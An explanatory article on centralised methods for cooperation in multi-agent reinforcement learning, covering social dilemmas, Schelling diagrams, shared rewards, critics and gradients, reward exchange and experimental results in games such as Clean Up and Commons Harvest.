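# Centralised methods for cooperation in multi-agent learning: shared rewards, critics, observations and gradients, and what they require

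## What is a social dilemma between learning agents, and what does it mean to solve it centrally?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment. At every step, each agent observes part of the environment, acts, and receives a number called its reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to action probabilities, and training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward over time. This is an optimisation problem when there is one agent, but when several agents each learn from their own reward, they can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent can gain by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. Centralised methods try to prevent the bad outcome by pooling something during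 training, such as rewards or observations, that separate learners would not share.

The usual model is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so training pushes agent i towards a larger expected value of r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) and so on, where r(t) is agent i's reward at step t. That reward depends on every agent's actions, which makes a dilemma possible. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team, and if they always sum to zero, the game is purely competitive. Social dilemmas are among the mixed cases in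 between.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma for two learners

The smallest example has one state and one move. Two agents each cooperate or defect. An agent that defects gains 1 for itself, and an agent that cooperates gives the other agent 3. In each cell agent 1's payoff comes first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

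Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the same numbers for their Prisoner's Dilemma. A policy here is a single probability of cooperating, p1 for agent 1 and p2 for agent 2. Agent 1 collects 1 whenever it defects, which happens with probability 1 − p1, and 3 whenever agent 2 cooperates, which happens with probability p2. Its expected payoff is therefore

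V1 = (1 − p1) + 3·p2

and by symmetry V2 = (1 − p2) + 3·p1.

An independent learner treats the other agent as part of the environment and changes its own policy in whichever direction raises its own payoff. The derivative of V1 with respect to p1 is −1 for every value of p2, so every update lowers p1. Agent 2's updates lower p2 in the same way. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.9, where each agent earns 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8, and each update lowers each probability by 0.1. After one round each agent earns 2.6, because its own change raised its payoff by 0.1 and the other agent's change lowered it by 0.3. After nine rounds both probabilities are zero and each agent earns 1.

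*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analyses where learners of this kind end up in any two-player, two-action game. In general, the derivative contains a term that varies with the other player's probability. With the payoffs above, that term's coefficient is zero, and the paper proves that the learners then converge to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone) on the boundary. The only such pair here is mutual defection. The learners reach it even though they know both payoff tables and see each other's probabilities after every step, so missing information is not what drives p1 down.

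In this deliberately simple example, each policy is one fixed probability with no memory, so the slope of −1 describes learners that cannot reciprocate cooperation or defection. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember the last round can reciprocate, and Leibo and colleagues list direct reciprocity among the mechanisms that can stabilise cooperation in such games.

### Dilemmas that take many steps

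The general condition for a social dilemma uses four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. They call these last two inequalities greed and fear, terms that here describe only the payoffs. T > R is greed because an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S is fear because an agent facing a defector does better by defecting too.

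The Prisoner's Dilemma above (R = 3, P = 1, T = 4, S = 0) has both greed and fear. Chicken, with R = 3, P = 0, T = 4 and S = 1, has only greed. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, P = 1, T = 3 and S = 0, has only fear. Cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, but the partner might defect.

Sharing a fishery or keeping an irrigation ditch clear takes more than one move. An agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, it sees only part of the situation, and it can cooperate to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues defined the sequential social dilemma to cover such cases. The definition starts with a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperative and the other as defecting. Agents play each other using policies from these sets, and their average long-run rewards fill a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities above for some starting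 states, the game together with those two sets is a sequential social dilemma.

Their Gathering game is an example of this procedure. Two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play after two hits. The researchers measured defection by the rate of beam use. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam heavily where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less where apples were plentiful. The researchers then used policies from the first kind of environment as defectors and policies from the second as cooperators, and the resulting payoff table was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

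This definition depends on the researcher's choice of what counts as cooperation. Leibo and colleagues had to cut a continuous measure at two thresholds, and some policies fall into neither set. The table also loses information. Gathering and Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt prey, both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found a change that encourages cooperation in Gathering and discourages it in Wolfpack.

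With more than two agents the table becomes unwieldy, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with two curves. Let R_c(k) be the average payoff of a cooperator, and R_d(k) that of a defector, when k of the N agents cooperate. The conditions become:

- R_c(N) > R_d(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
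- R_c(N) > R_c(1): cooperating together beats being the lone cooperator.
- R_d(k) > R_c(k + 1) for small k (fear), for large k (greed), or for both.

Hughes and colleagues write R_c(0) for the lone cooperator and R_c(i) in the last condition. This notation works there only if the index counts an agent's cooperating co-players, not the agent itself. They call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon; the harm comes later.

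A plot of the two curves is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives the number k of other agents that cooperate. One curve shows what the remaining agent earns by cooperating, R_c(k + 1), and the other shows what it earns by defecting, R_d(k). The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection curve is higher and rise where the cooperation curve is higher. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the payoff for defecting rises from 1 to 4 and the payoff for cooperating rises from 0 to 3. The lines are parallel, with defection always one unit higher, so the number of cooperators falls to zero. In Stag Hunt the lines cross, and both ends of the diagram are equilibria. Fear appears as a higher defection curve on the left of the diagram, and greed as a higher defection curve on the right.

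Du and colleagues also read the minimum viable coalition size off the diagram. This is the smallest number of cooperators at which each cooperator earns more than a player earns when everyone defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is two.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Research on cooperation between learning agents often uses two grid-world games. In both, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

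In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard, and their growth depends on a distant river. As waste builds up in the river, apple growth falls in proportion, and past a certain level it stops. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, with five agents, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step, growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river, and the game starts with the river already past that point. An agent can go and clean the river, but it eats nothing while cleaning, and the resulting apples grow near the agents that stayed in the orchard. This is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual makes a sacrifice to provide something that everyone can use.

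In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple can grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of nine such environments built to run fast on graphics processors. It sets the probability per step at 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 40 steps with three or more apples nearby and 1,000 steps with only one. An agent that takes the last apple gains a reward of 1 and permanently destroys the patch. Hughes and colleagues used higher probabilities that followed the same pattern. The suite has three layouts of Commons Harvest. The open layout has no internal walls, the closed layout has two rooms with one entrance each, and in the partnership layout each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.

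Researchers measure the Schelling diagrams of these games because nobody can derive them on paper. Hughes and colleagues enforced each kind of behaviour by altering the game. They stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and prevented some agents from cleaning in Clean Up. Guo and colleagues instead took their cooperators from agents trained on a common reward, which is one signal for all agents, such as the sum of their rewards. Their defectors came from agents that had each learned from their own reward. They averaged the results over 30 episodes and found greed in Clean Up, where it takes at least three cooperators to get apples growing, but an agent does better by staying in the orchard once enough agents clean. In Commons Harvest they found fear, since an agent does better cooperating if all the others cooperate, but better defecting once some of them defect.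 In the open layout of that game, a single defector badly damages everyone else's return.

The Harvest diagram may understate the incentive to defect. It compares only two ready-made kinds of policy, and its defectors strip whole patches. An agent that took slightly more than its share without killing the patch might still do better than a cooperator, but the diagram has no curve for it. The harm is clearer in Clean Up, where agents that each learned from their own reward ended with a return of zero in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

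Most experiments judge whether such a game has been solved by the sum or average of all agents' rewards. Du and colleagues point out that a designer could instead look at the reward of the worst-off agent, or add a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. The choice matters in Clean Up, where someone has to clean the river. In one set of runs by Hughes and colleagues, the group earned a large collective return even though two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

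### Who knows what, and when

A method can be centralised while the agents learn, while they act, or both. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sorts methods into three regimes on this basis.

| Regime | What the learning algorithm uses | How the agents act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralised training and execution | Information from all agents | One central controller receives all observations and chooses every action |
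| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Information from all agents | Each policy acts on its own observations |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's observations and actions, plus its reward signal | Each policy acts on its own observations |

A central controller turns the problem into a single-agent one, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions at every step. The controller also needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the agents run.

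Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement, and it avoids both problems at run time. It works because some components are needed only during training. A critic, for instance, is a learned estimate of future reward that is used to improve a policy and is not needed when the policy acts. A critic may therefore use every agent's observations and actions so long as the policies do not, as *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, explains. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that nobody has formally defined this regime, and includes in it anything used in learning that would be unavailable when the agents act. Fully decentralised learning makes the fewest assumptions and is the only option when there is no separate training phase. Some arrangements fall in between, such as one described in *Game-Theoretic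 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where agents exchange no information but share a single set of policy parameters.

These regimes grew out of work on teams. Amato traces the idea back to team decision theory in the 1950s. Members of a team all have the same reward, so the difficulty is coordination. Even his fully decentralised learners receive the team's joint reward. The name of a regime therefore specifies who has what information, but not whose reward each agent learns to maximise. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that a central learner greatly simplifies the analysis of cooperative problems but helps much less where agents have different goals, since pooling their data does not align those goals.

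### Four things to share

Agents in training can share their rewards, a critic, their observations, or the gradients and parameters with which they learn. For each, a useful question is whether sharing it changes an agent's objective or only the information the agent uses to pursue that objective. A quick way to tell is to check whether the slope of −1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above changes.

Sharing rewards changes the objective. If both agents receive V1 + V2 = 2 + 2·p1 + 2·p2, the slope in p1 becomes +2, so learning pushes towards cooperation.

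The effect of a critic depends on what it predicts. One that sees both agents' actions but predicts agent 1's own reward gives agent 1 a better estimate of the slope, but the slope is still −1. One that predicts the common reward gives a slope of +2, but that change comes from the common reward rather than from the critic. The literature often calls both "centralised critics". Du and colleagues distinguish them, saying that a single critic is enough when all agents receive the same team reward, while agents with private rewards each need their own.

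Pooling observations does not change each agent's objective. Telling agent 1 the value of p2 does not change the −1, because the −1 does not depend on p2. In a longer game, the extra information can still change behaviour, since an agent that sees who is cleaning the river can base its own actions on that. If pooling extends to a single controller that chooses every action, somebody must decide what the controller maximises, and choosing the group total does change the objective.

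The effect of sharing gradients depends on whose payoff they belong to. If the two agents average the slopes of their own payoffs, both −1, the result is still −1 and they keep defecting. If agent 2 instead sends agent 1 the slope of V2 in p1, which is 3, and agent 1 adds it to its own −1, the result is +2, the same update that the summed reward would have given.

### Control and observability

Each kind of sharing requires a party that can arrange it. Full control means that one party sets the rewards and learning rules of all the agents in the environment. A party can observe every agent without having this control. For example, a road operator might log every vehicle at a junction but have no say in what the manufacturers' driving software optimises.

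Full observability can mean that each acting agent has access to the whole state of the environment, or that only the trainer does. Amato distinguishes the two by describing the learning algorithm separately from the agent. The algorithm needs rewards to compare policies, but a policy can run without receiving any. If the acting agents all see the full state, a centrally computed policy splits trivially into one policy per agent. In the environments of Guo and colleagues, each agent sees only a window of 11 by 11 squares, while whoever runs the simulation can read the entire map. Many methods need only the trainer to have full access, and some need less than that. For example, a trainer that gives all agents a common reward must know what every agent earned, but doesn't need any information about the river.

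Such a trainer is easy to set up in a laboratory. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a central controller that collects joint actions, rewards and observations, and may even design every agent's policy. It notes that many applications lack such a controller, except where a simulator is easily accessible, as in video games and robotics. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) reports the same problem for traffic, where even methods that decentralise execution depend on central infrastructure during training. This may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical. Hughes and colleagues avoided training on the group's joint reward partly because of privacy, since the collective reward may not be available to anyone in realistic environments.

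## Does paying every agent the group's total reward produce cooperation?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a common reward is enough to make two learners cooperate because it changes the slope from −1 to +2. Few dilemmas are that simple, and in larger games it matters how much reward the agents have to share and whether agents pursuing the same total find a good way to reach it.

Reward exchange makes the amount of sharing adjustable. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its individual reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i learns from

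r′(i) = s·r(i) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

With s = 1, this is the individual reward. With s = 1/n, both coefficients equal 1/n, so every agent receives the group's average as a common reward. The sum and the average differ only by the factor n, so the same policies maximise both. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents reward exchange as a binding agreement between separate agents. A trainer that controls all the agents can compute the exchanged rewards itself without such an agreement.

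### How much sharing is enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 keeps s of its own payoff and receives 1 − s of agent 2's. Its expected payoff becomes

U1 = s·[(1 − p1) + 3·p2] + (1 − s)·[(1 − p2) + 3·p1]

Two terms contain p1. One contributes −s to the slope, because agent 1 keeps a fraction s of the 1 it gains by defecting. The other contributes 3·(1 − s), because agent 1 receives a fraction 1 − s of the 3 it gives to agent 2. The slope is therefore 3 − 4s, which is positive when s is below 3/4. At s = 1/2, where both agents receive the same reward, the slope is +1, half the earlier +2, because each agent here receives the average reward instead of the sum.

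At s = 0.7, a lone defector keeps 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the cooperator receives the other 1.2:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| Agent 1 defects | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 0.2 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant. Willis and colleagues call a dilemma resolved when cooperation is dominant for every agent. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s that agents can keep while the dilemma stays resolved. Here it is 3/4, where agents become indifferent between cooperating and defecting. For the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt given earlier, it is 2/3. Dominance is a demanding standard, but it suits learning agents because every update then pushes an agent towards cooperation, even if all the others still defect.

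The same calculation works for larger groups. Suppose a cooperating agent gives up c and produces a benefit b, which the other n − 1 agents share equally. Under reward exchange it bears only s·c of the cost, and it gets back (1 − s)/(n − 1) of b. Cooperation is dominant when the second amount exceeds the first, which rearranges to

s < b / (b + c(n − 1))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three, 1/3 for seven and about 0.03 for a hundred. It exceeds 1/n whenever b is larger than c, so a common reward is always more than enough in this family of games.

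The falling limit makes large groups look harder than they are. An agent's choice depends on the sharing ratio, which is how much it counts a co-player's reward compared with its own. This ratio is 0 with individual rewards and 1 with a common reward, and at the limit above it equals c/b for any group size. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent has to count each co-player's reward a third as much as its own, whether it has one co-player or six. It keeps less in the larger group only because it divides its reward among more agents.

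### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal shares are wasteful when an agent's actions affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-agent games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator creates a benefit of 3. In the symmetric game, the other two agents split the 3. In the cyclic game, agent 1's cooperation benefits only agent 2, agent 2's only agent 3, and agent 3's only agent 1. Equal exchange gives a limit of 3/5 in both games.

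A transfer matrix allows unequal shares. Each row shows how one agent divides its reward, so each row adds up to 1. For the cyclic game the best matrix is:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From agent 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In the first column, agent 1 ends up with 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of agent 2's. If it cooperates, it loses 3/4 × 1 and gains 1/4 × 3, so it breaks even. Equal exchange would also give it a share of agent 3's reward, but agent 1 cannot affect that reward, so the share would not encourage it to cooperate. Each agent can still keep 3/4 of its own reward however many agents are in the circle, whereas equal exchange among seven agents would let each keep only 1/3.

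No matrix improves on 3/5 in the symmetric game, because every agent depends equally on all the others. Many real cases probably lie in between. Willis and colleagues also analyse a circle in which an agent's influence halves with each step of distance. With the same payoffs, the fraction that agents can keep falls towards 3/7, not zero, as the circle grows, and each agent needs to share only with its two neighbours.

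Finding the best matrix requires knowing every agent's payoff under every combination of choices. Willis and colleagues find it with a linear program, and the solving time roughly triples with each extra agent, from 0.02 seconds for eight agents to 86 seconds for seventeen. Nobody can write down a full payoff table for Clean Up or Commons Harvest, and the experiments on those games use equal exchange.

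### Several equilibria can remain

A common reward makes cooperation a dominant strategy if each agent's cooperation raises the group total whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a social dilemma. Many games do not meet it, including some that Hughes and colleagues would count as social dilemmas.

One example is a three-agent game called *Too Many Cooks in Prison*. It has the payoffs of the symmetric game above, minus 1 for everyone if all three agents make the same choice. The group total is 6 if all cooperate, 7 if two do, 5 if one does and 0 if none do. The total is therefore highest with exactly one defector, but equal exchange treats all three agents alike, so it cannot determine which one defects. An unequal transfer matrix can, but the agents or their trainer must first pick the defector.

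In other games, the best outcome is clear and learners still miss it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that the joint policy with the highest common reward is always an equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited one agent would raise the common reward above its maximum. But there can be other equilibria. Suppose two agents each earn K if both take a risk, lose P if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. Neither agent gains by taking the risk alone, so both playing safe is also an equilibrium. It earns each agent K less than the best equilibrium, and K can be arbitrarily large.

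The Climb Game, a standard test from the 1990s, shows how learners end up in the wrong place. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell. The numbers are those in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the rows reordered:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
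| Agent 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If agent 2 acts at random, agent 1's reward averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for its three actions. Early in training, agent 1 therefore learns to avoid the action that can lead to the reward of 11, and agent 2 does the same. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both agents settled on action 3 over 50 runs of each method tested, even though their interests never conflict in this game.

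Sharing can make the worst equilibrium worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies congestion games, where agents choose routes or machines that slow down as more agents use them. Each agent minimises its own cost plus α, the sharing ratio, times everyone else's. With linear costs, the total cost at the worst equilibrium can be up to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the optimum. Caragiannis and colleagues first derived this bound for equally altruistic agents. It is 2.5 for selfish agents (α = 0) and 3 for agents that all minimise the total cost (α = 1). A driver that counts the delays its switch would cause others may stay in a bad arrangement that a selfish driver would leave, so the arrangement persists.

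By contrast, the bound for the best equilibrium improves with sharing. Chen and colleagues bound its cost at 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a factor that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. These bounds are worst cases over a whole class of games. In a simpler class, where identical agents each pick one machine, even the worst pure equilibrium improves with sharing. A common reward therefore makes the optimum an equilibrium in all these games, but which equilibrium the agents find depends on where they start and how they learn.

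### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) ran early experiments on how far sharing rewards helps with this problem (*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*). They trained agents on a weighted average of their own reward and their partner's. They call agents fully prosocial when the two weights are equal, and two such agents have a common reward.

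In their matrix game, each agent gets 2 if both hunt, 1 if it forages, and g < 1 if it hunts alone. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria. A selfish agent does better by hunting if the probability that its partner hunts is above (1 − g)/(2 − g). The threshold for a prosocial agent is half that, so with g = −4 it falls from 83% to 42%. More starting points therefore lead to joint hunting, but two prosocial agents that each expect the other to forage will still forage.

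Peysakhovich and Lerer prove more generally that the range of starting points that lead to joint hunting grows as either agent puts more weight on its partner's reward. They also prove that if just one agent puts enough weight on its partner's reward, learning can no longer end in foraging. But that agent may have to weight its partner's reward more than its own, in which case a common reward, which weights them equally, isn't enough.

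The experiments broadly agreed. Selfish pairs did badly when hunting alone was costly. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. With five agents, the results depended on who interacted with whom. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt if the other four played only with that agent, but it had little effect if everyone played with everyone.

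The "weak-link" game was the clearest failure. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. Even with all five agents prosocial and a high multiple, they coordinated poorly, because an agent that raises its effort alone does not raise the minimum and so only lowers the group total. Every level of equal effort is therefore an equilibrium under a common reward too.

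Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural-network policies in four two-agent games, three on small grids and one based on the video game Pong. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but they helped least in a grid version of the Stag Hunt. In that game the stag follows the nearest agent, so during early random play the agent it follows tends to step on it alone, get hurt and learn to avoid it. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt even for fairly large penalties, because they hardly ever caught it together by chance. These experiments are small by current standards. Their main finding is that sharing rewards makes the good equilibrium easier to reach, but whether agents reach it depends on how they explore.

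### Five sharing ratios in nine games

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of sharing ratios, across the nine SocialJax environments. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, at ratios of 0 (individual reward), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (common reward). Coins has two agents, Clean Up and the three Commons Harvest layouts have seven each, and the rest have four to six.

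Five of the environments are new here:

- **Coins:** an agent earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.
- **Coop Mining:** an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or join one to three others to mine gold for 8 each.
- **Mushrooms:** some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them and others reward the group.
- **Gift Refinement:** a token triples when an agent gives it away, and can do so twice.
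- **Prisoner's Dilemma arena:** agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and their collections determine their payoffs when they meet.

The table gives the mean return and standard deviation at each ratio. The last column gives the smallest ratio that achieves at least 95% of the best return, which is Guo and colleagues' criterion.

| Environment | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Smallest sufficient ratio |
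| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 | 0.5 |
| Harvest, open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 | 1 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 | 0.5 |
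| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 | 0.5 |

A common reward beat individual rewards in all nine environments, often by a lot. The return rose from 67 to 420 in the open Harvest layout and from 0 to 970 in Clean Up. This is good evidence that giving every agent the group's total reward usually produces cooperation when one party trains all of them.

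Full sharing was often unnecessary, and in Clean Up it was the worst of the four sharing arrangements. A sharing ratio of 0.25 gave a return of 1,260, and a ratio of 0.5 gave 1,780, almost twice the return under full sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions led to reward.

The 95% criterion makes some of the differences look sharper than they are. In the open Harvest layout, a ratio of 0.75 gave a return of 393, just short of the 399 required. The common reward gave 420, and the gap between the two returns is smaller than the standard deviation at the common reward. It is therefore safer to conclude that this layout needs a lot of sharing, but not necessarily full sharing. The need for full sharing is much clearer in Gift Refinement, where lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.75 cut the return from 505 to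 342.

For some of these games, the rules give a rough estimate of the ratio at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, which can be compared with the results. In Coins, an agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 and leaves the other agent 2 worse off, or 3 if the other would otherwise have collected it. Taking the coin should therefore stop being worthwhile at a ratio of 1/2 or 1/3 respectively, and the return did jump between 0.25 and 0.5. The same reasoning fits Gift Refinement badly. An agent that gives away a token loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so a gift should be worthwhile at any ratio above 1/3, but the return started rising below that ratio and kept rising far above it.

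Guo and colleagues attribute the result to especially strong incentives to free-ride. Judging by the arithmetic, agents at intermediate ratios may instead have had an incentive to give but not fully learned to do so. An experiment that records only returns cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimating the self-interest level by training

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried to separate them by making the learning problem easier. They used three environments from Melting Pot, the suite on which most of SocialJax is based: Commons Harvest and Clean Up with seven agents, and a mushroom game with five. Each agent had its own network. They trained in two phases:

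1. **Pretraining:** a single agent learned the environment alone, and the researchers then added agents one at a time up to the full number. Every agent learned from its individual reward.
2. **Training:** starting from these policies, they introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine steps, from about 0.8 down to 1/n.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps, and the full experiment ran with five random seeds. Pretraining teaches the agents how apples and pollution work before they interact with one another, and it also gives them selfish habits. If agents abandon those habits at some value of s, that is stronger evidence for cooperation than if they had started from scratch.

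In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well during pretraining, and groups of five to seven stripped the patches. With more agents, each one bears a smaller share of the future loss from an apple it takes now. The total return at the values of s that matter was:

| Self-interest s | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | – |
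| Clean Up | – | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by finding the s with the highest mean return, then the largest s that was not significantly worse. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group. Their estimates are between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Under a common reward, s = 0.14 in both games, so agents could keep about twice as much of their own reward.

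The Commons Harvest estimate rests on a large jump, from 295 to 540. The Clean Up estimate is more fragile. The return at s = 0.29 differed from the best return with a p-value of 0.06, which was significant under the threshold of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues had set. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest.

In Clean Up recordings from one seed, three pretrained agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

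Willis and colleagues also tested skipping the curriculum and putting copies of the single-agent policies directly into a full group. The agents did not cooperate with individual rewards. They did cooperate with a common reward, at the estimated level, and at an s slightly above it, though they learned more slowly there. The estimated level gave the best return in both games. So agents can learn to cooperate above the level if they have not already learned to act selfishly. The level is the most of their own reward they can keep and still escape from a selfish outcome.

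Since nobody knows the best possible return in these games, the method measures cooperation against the best return that the agents learned to achieve, which can be poor. In Commons Harvest, the agent that trained alone earned the highest return. Willis and colleagues remark that seven agents with a common reward would all be better off if one followed the solo policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. The agents did not learn to do this, although the common reward gave each of them an incentive to.

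For seven agents, s = 0.25 corresponds to a sharing ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues' return in Clean Up also peaked at that ratio, so two separate implementations give the same best amount of sharing in that game. Their results differ for Commons Harvest. The estimate of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of 0.4, but in the open SocialJax layout a ratio of 0.5 produced only two-thirds of the return under a common reward. Both the maps and the training differ, and no experiment has varied one while holding the other fixed.

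### Two results for the mushroom game

The results differ more for the mushrooms. Sharing raised the return from 232 to 415 in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but it brought no improvement in Willis and colleagues' experiments, where the return fell slightly as s decreased.

Both versions have five agents and similar rewards. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the four that did not eat it. An agent that prefers green to red appears to make a sacrifice, because it receives 0.4 instead of 1.

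Willis and colleagues found that, in their version, an agent that makes this sacrifice eventually gains from it. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when its co-players eat the new ones. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore eat green mushrooms. Their Schelling diagram also showed that the group total was highest with one defector among the five agents, which violates their definition of a social dilemma. If agents' interests conflict little, reward exchange can do little to improve cooperation.

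The agents discovered this only because of the curriculum. An agent on its own receives the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom, so it learns to prefer green and keeps that preference as other agents join. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green arrives many steps later.

Guo and colleagues describe no such curriculum. Their agents may have been stuck on red mushrooms when they learned from individual rewards, and sharing may have helped by making the benefit of green and blue ones immediate. In that case, reward exchange fixed a learning failure rather than a dilemma. But their version also has two different rules that favour red. Red mushrooms can regrow after an agent eats any colour, and eating one freezes the agent for 10 steps, compared with 15 for green and 20 for blue. Their version may therefore contain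 a real conflict.

Their Schelling diagram shows a dilemma, but its defectors are agents that learned from individual rewards and may not have learned what was best for them. Training agents in the SocialJax version with the curriculum would help determine whether the dilemma is real.

### When rewards can be added

All these methods add up the agents' rewards, which assumes that a reward of 1 means the same for each agent. Willis and colleagues (2023) list this among the limitations of reward transfer, which needs a common currency that all agents value equally. In Clean Up, every agent receives 1 per apple, so the assumption causes no trouble. It is harder to justify for agents with different tasks or designers.

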